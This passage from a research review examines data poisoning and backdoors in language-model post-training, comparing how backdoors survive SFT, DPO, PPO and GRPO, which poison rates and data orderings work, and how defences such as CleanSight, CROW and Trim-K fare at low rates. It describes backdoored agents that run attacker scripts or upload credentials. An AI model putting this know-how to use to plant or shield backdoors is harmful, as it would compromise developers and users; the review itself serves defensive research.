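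Rando and Tramèr did plant a backdoor through PPO by poisoning 5 percent of the preference pairs. They used older Llama 2 models and a more conspicuous trigger, and neither paper shows which of these differences mattered. Five percent therefore seems to be a borderline rate that works in some setups and fails in others.

In a three-stage experiment, Sanderson and colleagues poisoned the SFT data, ran clean DPO, and then ran PPO with 5 percent of the reward model's pairs poisoned. The clean DPO stage largely suppressed the backdoor, and the poisoned reward model failed to restore it. This result is evidence against their conclusion that clean preference training deactivates the SFT backdoor without eliminating it. In the two-stage experiments, no clean stage came between the two poisoned ones. When the attacker poisoned both DPO and the reward model, the backdoor persisted through PPO. The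 three-stage runs never paired a poisoned DPO stage with clean PPO, so we don't know whether a backdoor planted in DPO would survive clean PPO.

### Who could reach two stages?

A contractor could reach both stages if the developer used the same people for both jobs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. To carry out the split attack that succeeded against DPO, a contractor with an average share of both datasets would have to poison 7 percent of their fine-tuning work and 40 percent of their preference pairs. Attacking through DPO alone at the 1.5 percent rate would mean poisoning 60 percent of their pairs. Access to both stages would therefore make the attack easier to hide, but it would already be possible without it. With PPO, one contractor would still have too few pairs. All of this assumes that the contractor can put the trigger in the prompts.

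A vendor that supplies both kinds of data has no such limit, and could make sure that both datasets use the same trigger.

A public dataset can also be used in two training stages. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used 15,096 preferred responses from Anthropic's preference data for SFT and 9,369 pairs from the same source for DPO. A publisher who marked a harmful answer as preferred could have influenced both stages with one edit, although the safety classifier used to filter the DPO pairs might have caught an openly harmful answer.

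Two attackers who don't know each other are much less likely to help each other, because they would choose different triggers. Sanderson and colleagues tested this with Llama by poisoning 1 percent of the SFT refusals (45 examples) with one trigger and 1 percent of the DPO pairs (about 425) with another. Instead of success rates, they reported scores from a clean reward model, where lower means more harmful. The average score was 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the SFT trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger. Both triggers together gave about the same scores as the DPO trigger alone.

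With PPO and 3 percent of the reward model's pairs poisoned, the SFT trigger had no measurable effect and the other trigger had almost none. The strong results for combined poison therefore apply to one attacker, or to several who agree on a trigger, and don't show that unrelated attackers pose a larger threat together.

### Clean data mixed in or added afterwards

The order of the data also matters within a single fine-tuning run. Souly and colleagues placed the poisoned examples and their matching refusals at the beginning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's fine-tuning, at the end, or throughout. Spreading them throughout worked best. Poison at the beginning mostly failed because training on the harmless instructions that followed gradually removed the backdoor. Poison at the end worked about as well as spread-out poison if there were at least 100 poisoned examples, but 20 were too few.

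That last result surprised the researchers, because 20 examples at the beginning did leave some effect. They suggest that the earlier harmless training somehow made the backdoor harder to learn. Poison at the end was also much less effective when the learning rate fell towards zero, as it does in many real runs. An annotator usually can't choose the order of the data, but developers commonly shuffle it, which would be the best arrangement for the annotator.

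When the poisoned examples came first, training on 100,000 clean examples afterward reduced the attack's success rate to near zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. When Souly and colleagues instead mixed the poison into a dataset of that size, the clean data barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. Mixed-in poison probably keeps renewing the backdoor during training, which poison confined to an earlier stage can't do. A fixed number of poisoned examples can therefore implant a backdoor in one stage that doesn't survive the rest of the pipeline.

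Far fewer clean examples were needed to weaken the backdoor when they directly contradicted the planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues trained two GPT-3.5-turbo models to answer in German after a trigger, using 90 and 180 poisoned examples out of 10,000. They then trained the models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples brought the attack's success rate below 30 percent, though not to zero. A developer who didn't know about the backdoor would have no reason to write these examples, but developers collect examples of refusals anyway.

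### Backdoors planted in pretraining

Pretraining poison has to survive every stage of post-training, so it is a useful comparison even though the attacker's access is different. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch and turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. The poison trained them to download and run a script from the attacker's server when they saw a trigger, which was either a row of unusual punctuation marks or any file path containing the word "anthropic". In the more effective version, the poisoned documents stated the rule in ordinary prose.

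All of the post-training data was clean: about 144,000 SFT examples, the 9,369 DPO pairs and 200 command-line tasks for GRPO. With 0.1 percent of the pretraining data poisoned, the file path triggered the attack in the largest model on 92 percent of prompts after SFT, 91.3 percent after DPO and 92.7 percent after GRPO. A prompt counted as a success if the agent ran the script in at least one of 32 attempts. In a single attempt, the rate after GRPO was 50.9 percent.

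The attack was usually much weaker at lower poison rates. The table uses the same 32-attempt measure, and each row comes from a single training run.

| Model and trigger | Poisoned documents | Poison rate | After SFT | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, punctuation | About 500,000 | 0.1% | 22.5% | 24.2% | 20.0% |
| 4B, punctuation | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| 4B, punctuation | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 1.4% |
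| 1.7B, punctuation | 50,000 | 0.025% | 30.1% | 29.4% | 20.8% |
| 1.7B, file path | 2,500 | 0.001% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 4B, file path | 250 | 0.00005% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The backdoor survived at 0.0005 percent, as Hu and colleagues emphasise, but the 1.4 percent figure corresponds to only about 22 malicious commands in 32,000 attempts. The runs also varied a great deal. At 0.1 percent, three runs of the 4B model that differed only in random seed ended between 3.8 and 20 percent. The low-rate results show that traces of a backdoor can last through post-training, but we can't infer from them how success depends on the number of documents. None of the runs with 250 documents, the number that was enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor in pretraining, produced a working attack after post-training.

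### Why the studies disagree on persistence

Later clean training may be more likely to remove a planted behaviour if its data teaches the opposite. The best comparison is in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, where Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) planted several behaviours by poisoning 0.1 percent of the pretraining data, then put all the models through the same clean SFT and DPO. A backdoor that produced gibberish survived, even when they cut the poison rate to 0.001 percent. A backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests did not measurably survive. The safety data directly opposed the second behaviour but not the first. However, the models may never have learned the harmful behaviour properly, since the trigger often made them write incoherent text.

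Later reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks may not weaken the attack. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) started with an agent whose SFT data was 5 percent poisoned and trained it with GRPO on 200 clean retail tasks. Task success rose from about 35 to 45 percent, while the attack success rate stayed above 99 percent. The trigger never appeared during this training, and the reward depended only on finishing the task, so nothing discouraged the malicious action.

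In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) put coding models with a backdoor that uploaded a file of credentials through two clean training stages. SFT on ordinary programming work cut the backdoor's success rate from 100 percent to between 7 and 20 percent, depending on the model. GRPO on programming tasks then left the rate almost unchanged. An attacker could raise the final rate for the 7-billion-parameter model from 20 to 76 percent by training the backdoored model further before release, but this requires control of the model's weights, which someone who only supplies data doesn't have.

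Clean fine-tuning does not always weaken the poison, either. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes an attack on the written reasoning that models learn to imitate. The attack survived when a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained for three epochs on poisoned reasoning and then for three epochs on an equal amount of clean reasoning.

The amount of later training differs too. Sanderson and colleagues' DPO stage made about 2,700 updates to the model. Hu and colleagues made about 220, at a fifth of the learning rate, although each update used more pairs. Hu and colleagues also planted their strongest backdoors with roughly half a million documents, while Sanderson and colleagues used at most 180 poisoned refusals. Given the larger amount of poison and the lighter later training, it is not surprising that Hu and colleagues' backdoors survived better.

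Model size might also matter, but the evidence is mixed. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, larger models kept more of the backdoor, while Zhan and colleagues found that their 7-billion-parameter model kept more than their 30-billion-parameter one. Souly and colleagues cite Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who found that backdoors in a Claude model survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models that reasoned in hidden text. Zhang and colleagues note that those backdoors came from fine-tuning on far more malicious data than most annotators could supply.

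An attacker who supplies the last training stage faces no later training that could undo the attack. In a recipe that ends with automatically checked tasks, that attacker is the task supplier, so it was realistic for Guo and colleagues to measure the effect of their 200 malicious prompts straight after the poisoned stage. If the attacker is instead an SFT annotator whose work comes before a large round of safety training, measuring that early would probably overstate the threat.

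## Do defences tested at high poison rates work at low ones?

Some defences probably also work at low poison rates, but researchers have seldom checked. Four recent studies ran their main defence tests with 5 to 100 percent of the data poisoned, and only one also tested below 5 percent. Its defence still caught at least 97 percent of triggered inputs when 1 percent of the training data was poisoned. In another study, the defence changed the model more than an attack on 5 percent of the data did. The best example of re-testing at realistic rates comes from federated learning, in which many devices train one model. The attacks did little damage at those rates, and limiting how much data each device could contribute was an effective defence.

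### Repairing a poisoned model

MB-Defense, the repair method that Kim and Lee tested on their 32 poisoned models, uses backdoors to fight a backdoor. The developer doesn't know the attacker's trigger, so it plants four triggers of its own in the fine-tuning data. Each is a short string such as "mn", paired with a fixed sequence of random words, and each takes up 1 percent of the examples. The aim is to make the model represent all triggers in a similar way, including the attacker's. The developer then trains the model on 128 clean examples to minimise

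L = −log π(y | x) − λ log σ(π(y | x_d) / π(y_d | x_d))

Here x is an ordinary prompt, y is its normal answer, x_d is the same prompt with one of the developer's triggers, y_d is the random words, and λ is 0.1. The first term preserves ordinary answers. The second trains the model to give the normal answer despite the developer's trigger, which should also disable the attacker's trigger.

This repair worked very well against attacks that poisoned 20 percent of the data. In the two larger models, the attacks succeeded on 36 to 96 percent of triggered instructions before the repair and on at most 3.7 percent afterwards. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same number of clean examples often left the backdoor almost intact. But the repair also made the model less accurate on ordinary instructions. An unpoisoned Qwen3-8B followed 90 percent of them correctly, while the repaired versions followed 77 to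 89 percent.

Kim and Lee did not test the repair at any other attack rate, because they considered attacks at 10 percent too weak. In the model they used to choose the rate, only two of the four triggers were weak at 10 percent. With 5,200 poisoned examples, a rare token and a distinctive writing style each worked about 12 percent of the time, but an inserted sentence worked 64 percent of the time and an unusual sentence structure 70 percent. They could have tested the repair at 10 percent with those last two triggers.

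A lower rate would also change the ratio of the attacker's examples to the developer's. At 20 percent, the attacker's 10,400 examples outnumbered the developer's 2,080 by five to one. If the attacker had only 52 examples, as in Yan and colleagues' smallest attack, the developer's would outnumber them by 40 to one. This might make the repair easier, or the model might learn the developer's triggers without linking them to the attacker's.

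The method's results also depend on the number of defensive triggers. In a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, the rare-token attack worked only 7.3 percent of the time without any defence. Four defensive triggers reduced this to zero, but six raised it to 78.9 percent. Kim and Lee suggest that six triggers taught the model to respond strangely to anything odd in a prompt. The defence might therefore strengthen a backdoor that was too weak to work by itself, and backdoors are more likely to be that weak when poison is scarce.

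Das and colleagues tested a different repair method, CROW, at several poison rates. Triggered inputs tend to cause abrupt changes in a model's internal activity from one layer to the next, so CROW fine-tunes the model to smooth these changes. The researchers had GPT-5-nano score the negativity of each model's answers from 0 to 1. The original Llama 2 model scored 0.13. The table gives average scores for models they trained with Virtual Prompt Injection to be negative about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. CleanGen, in the last column, corrects a model's answers as the model writes them.

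| Poison rate | No defence | After CROW | With CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 33% | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| 100% | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.14 |

CROW removed only about a quarter of the added negativity at a 5 percent poison rate, and at higher rates the models became more negative after the repair. A high rate was therefore the harder test for CROW, as Das and colleagues assume in arguing for stress tests. CROW might do better at 1 percent or less, but a method that leaves most of the bias at 5 percent is a poor choice. CROW also lowered these models' average score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, from 46 to about 40 percent.

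### Checking the model while it is in use

CleanGen was much more effective, and its results hardly changed with the poison rate. It compares the probability the suspect model gives each token with the probability from a trusted reference model. If the suspect model's probability is far higher, CleanGen uses the reference model's token instead. The models' MMLU scores did not fall, but running two models roughly doubles the computing required.

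The experiment gave CleanGen an ideal reference, the model Das and colleagues started from when they planted the bias. A developer who suspected that its fine-tuning data was poisoned could use the model from before fine-tuning, but that model would lack what fine-tuning had taught. With a less suitable reference, CleanGen might replace good answers as well as poisoned ones.

Evidence at lower rates comes from models that answer questions about images. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on 3,000 examples, each with an image, a question and an answer. In their main tests, half the images contained a trigger, and the model learned to respond to it with a message announcing a hack. The researchers noticed that a trigger draws the model's attention away from the question and towards the image.

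Their defence, CleanSight, uses this as a warning sign. For each attention head (a component that determines which parts of the input influence one another) in three middle layers, it divides the attention on the image by the attention on the question. This gives a list of ratios s₁, s₂ and so on. CleanSight compares them with the mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ of the same ratios for 200 clean examples:

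d = √( Σ ((sᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ)² )

If d is higher than it is for 99 percent of the clean examples, CleanSight makes the model ignore the parts of the image that attract unusual attention.

The table shows the attack success rate without and with CleanSight for three kinds of visual trigger.

| Poison rate | Poisoned examples | Small patch | Faint overlaid picture | Invisible pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
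| 50% | 1,500 | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 98.8% → 0% |
| 10% | 300 | 98.8% → 0% | 92.6% → 0% | 37.1% → 0.03% |
| 1% | 30 | 100% → 0% | 87.5% → 2.7% | 57.0% → 2.3% |
| 0.1% | 3 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

At a 1 percent poison rate, CleanSight detected 97 to 100 percent of triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 1 to 7 percent of clean ones. It compares each new input with clean data, so it doesn't need to find a group of poisoned examples. As long as the trigger still attracts attention, it makes little difference whether the model learned it from 30 examples or 1,500. Zhang and colleagues also tried to hide this attention by penalising it during the attacker's training. With CleanSight in place, none of those attacks worked more than 7.4 percent of the time.

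Zhang and colleagues conclude from the bottom row that a defence is unnecessary at 0.1 percent. But 0.1 percent of their dataset is three examples, so the result shows only that three were too few. The same rate may not be safe in a larger dataset. In a set of 300,000, it would give the attacker 300 examples, and 300 were enough to make the patch work 98.8 percent of the time in the small dataset. The fine-tuning experiments with language models suggest that such an attack could survive the extra clean data.

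### When the defence costs more than the attack

A defence can also harm a model by discarding good data or restricting what the model learns. If that harm stays the same while the attack gets smaller, the defence eventually does more damage than the attack would have done.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, measured this for preference training using the simplified model from their work on the minimum number of flips. In that model, flipping a pair's label shifts the gradient by a magnitude of β‖v‖, where v is the difference between the features of the two responses. A developer can calculate this magnitude for every pair without knowing which labels are false.

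Their main defence, Trim-K, removes the K pairs with the largest possible shifts, where K is the greatest number of flips that the developer expects. It doesn't try to identify the flipped pairs. The difference between the gradient after trimming and the gradient from the full clean dataset is at most

(Kδ + S) / N + Kδ / (N − K)

where N is the number of pairs, S is the sum of the K largest shifts, and δ is the largest shift among the pairs that remain. The first term limits the harm from discarding clean data. The second limits the harm from flips that survive the trimming. Both terms shrink when K is a smaller share of N, so a developer who correctly expected few flips could trim lightly and lose little.

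The main experiment used 160,000 pairs and a fixed budget of 48,000 flips, or 30 percent, which Yang and colleagues describe as a severe stress test. They measured how far each model's choices were from those of a model trained on clean labels, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models behave identically. When the attacker flipped the pairs with the largest shifts, trimming reduced the distance from 0.155 to 0.018. But under a more carefully targeted attack, trimming increased the distance from 0.289 to 0.335, because it removed only 42 percent of the flipped pairs.

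Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model reduced the distance under the targeted attack to 0.118. Most of the reduction came from the penalty itself, which gave a distance of 0.130 without trimming.

In a smaller experiment with 6,000 pairs, the researchers varied the number of flips. The table compares ordinary DPO with DPO that used both trimming and the penalty, on Stanford Human Preferences, Anthropic's preference data and UltraFeedback. Each cell gives the distance without the defence, then with it. These distances can't be compared with those in the larger experiment because they come from a different test.

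| Flipped pairs | Stanford | Anthropic | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 (5%) | 0.015 → 0.030 | 0.015 → 0.039 | 0.010 → 0.024 |
| 600 (10%) | 0.035 → 0.034 | 0.034 → 0.048 | 0.024 → 0.027 |
| 1,200 (20%) | 0.076 → 0.038 | 0.083 → 0.066 | 0.049 → 0.029 |
| 1,800 (30%) | 0.110 → 0.039 | 0.120 → 0.071 | 0.071 → 0.030 |

The defence helped on all three datasets at attack rates of 20 and 30 percent. At 5 percent, it left the model at least twice as far from the clean one as the attack alone did. The penalty had the same strength at every attack rate, so the harm it did didn't shrink as the rate fell. Trimming without the penalty did less harm at 5 percent but didn't help there either. Yang and colleagues didn't test lower rates, but against the 0.5 percent of labels that a small group of annotators might flip, this penalty would probably do more harm than good.

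Estimating K, the number of flipped labels, correctly mattered less than deciding whether to use the penalty at all, which depends on how large an attack the developer expects. With 20 percent of the labels flipped, DPO with the penalty stayed closer to the clean model than ordinary DPO did for every assumed K from zero to 32 percent of the data.

These distances don't measure the quality of the answers, since a model can differ from the clean one without being worse. The experiments also trained simple scoring functions on fixed text features, not whole language models, and the attacks did not use a trigger. A developer could not use the average distance to rule out backdoors, because a backdoor that affected one prompt in a million would barely change it.

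### Most alarms can be false even when a filter works

Suppose a developer has 100,000 fine-tuning examples and a filter that catches 97 percent of poison while wrongly flagging 1 percent of clean data. These assumed figures are close to CleanSight's better results at 1 percent poison, although CleanSight checks inputs to a finished model and doesn't filter training data. If p is the poison rate, the share of flagged examples that are really poisoned (the filter's precision) is

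0.97p / (0.97p + 0.01(1 − p))

| | 5% poison | 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples | 5,000 | 100 |
| Poisoned examples caught | 4,850 | 97 |
| Clean examples wrongly flagged | 950 | 999 |
| Precision | 84% | 9% |
| Poisoned examples left | 150 | 3 |

At a poison rate of 0.1 percent, 91 percent of the alarms are false, but the developer is better protected than at 5 percent because only three poisoned examples remain instead of 150. According to the formula fitted to Souly and colleagues' results for Llama, 150 examples would produce a harmful-compliance backdoor that works about 86 percent of the time, while with three it would work less than 0.1 percent of the time. A researcher who looked only at precision would wrongly conclude that the defence worked better at 5 percent.

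False alarms are acceptable if they are easy to deal with. Deleting every flagged example in the low-poison case would remove 1 percent of the developer's clean data. Alternatively, someone could read all 1,096 flagged examples. At five minutes each and $20 an hour, this would take about 91 hours and cost about $1,800, whereas reading the whole dataset would take over 8,300 hours. Reading only helps if the reviewer can recognise the poison, which would be hard if it were a correctly labelled example or a favourable mention of a brand.

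Deletion would be more harmful if the false alarms fell mainly on one kind of data. A filter that mistook refusals for poison, for example, could remove much of the competing data that protects the model. CleanSight avoids this problem because it doesn't delete anything. When Zhang and colleagues made it treat every image as suspicious, the model's score on clean questions fell by about 10 points in one experiment. Normally it wrongly flagged only 4 percent of clean images, so the average loss would be about 0.4 points.

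The calculation assumes that the filter catches 97 percent of the poison at both rates. That may be reasonable for a filter that compares each example with trusted clean data, but it is doubtful for clustering methods, which sort the suspect dataset into groups and look for one that seems out of place. These methods have to learn what poison looks like from the poison itself, and 100 examples may be too few to form a visible group.

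A simple model shows why. Suppose that some measurement of the model's internal activity has a variance of 1 among clean examples, and that the trigger raises it by D without changing its spread. The variance of the whole dataset along this measurement is then

1 + p(1 − p)D²

If D is 5, poisoned examples are on average five standard deviations from the clean mean, and a detector that already used the right measurement would find nearly all of them. But a clustering method usually has to find that measurement first, often by looking for directions in which the data varies unusually. Poison at 5 percent raises the variance from 1 to about 2.19, but at 0.1 percent it raises it only to 1.025. Ordinary differences between subjects or languages could easily have a larger effect, so the method might separate Polish from English and leave the poison mixed in with both.

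This also explains how NIST's warning about filters and small amounts of poison can be true alongside CleanSight's good results at 1 percent. A filter that needs many poisoned examples to learn from gets worse as they become rare, but one that learns only from clean data doesn't necessarily. A test at 5 percent may not reveal this difference. To check for it, researchers would have to keep the clean data fixed, reduce the poison to 100 or even 30 examples, and measure how many poisoned examples remain after filtering and whether the backdoor still works.

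### How federated learning researchers re-tested attacks

Researchers have already done this kind of reassessment for federated learning, in which each phone or other device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them. The server never receives the data, so it can't filter out bad examples. Someone who controls enough devices can poison the shared model by training their copies on false data.

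Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, compared the assumptions in earlier attacks with how companies use federated learning. Some attacks assumed that up to 25 percent of devices were compromised, which would be 250 million devices for an app with a billion installations. The attacks looked much less dangerous at lower rates. With 0.1 percent of devices compromised, which would still be a million devices for that app, data poisoning reduced accuracy on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, from 83.4 to 81.4 percent.

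The researchers also found that capping the amount of data from each device was an effective defence against data poisoning. The cap prevents an attacker with few devices from compensating by putting a large amount of poison on each one. The attacker has to control more devices instead, which is usually harder than generating more data.

The attacker's cost depends on the type of device as well as the number. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) compares the dollar cost of breaking into real devices with the cost of creating fake ones. Fake devices are cheaper, but compromised ones give the attacker genuine user data, which can help in designing a stronger attack. The paper therefore proposes a mixed strategy in which the attacker breaks into a few devices, trains a generative model on their data, and uses the model to produce more data. If, for illustration,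 a compromised device cost $1 and a fake one cost 5 cents, a million compromised devices would cost $1 million and a million fake ones would cost $50,000. The attack rate would be the same, but many more people could afford the fake devices.

Post-training researchers could use the same approach by starting with the number of annotators or accounts that contribute to a dataset, estimating what it would cost to control some of them, and testing attacks and defences at the resulting budget. A free chat account is closer to a fake device, and a paid specialist with a verified degree is closer to a compromised device. An experiment that assumes 5 percent of the data is poisoned should therefore state how many people or accounts an attacker would need to control.

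Caps on contributions would also work for some kinds of post-training data. OpenAI's limit of 200 prompts per customer for InstructGPT restricted how much each customer could contribute, whether or not it was meant as a defence. A cap of 1 percent per worker would have greatly reduced the share of the data that came from Anthropic's most prolific crowdworkers, but would have required at least 100 workers. A cap on individuals does little to restrict a data vendor or a user with many accounts.

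The reassuring result about low attack rates may not carry over to language-model backdoors. Shejwalkar and colleagues studied attacks meant to make a model less accurate in general, which face much more competing data than a backdoor does. In a post-training set of a million examples, a cap of 100 per person would limit each contributor to 0.01 percent, which should make general damage negligible. But Souly and colleagues' Llama model complied with most triggered harmful requests after training on about 30 poisoned examples, so the cap would have to be below that to stop someone with a single account from planting such a backdoor.
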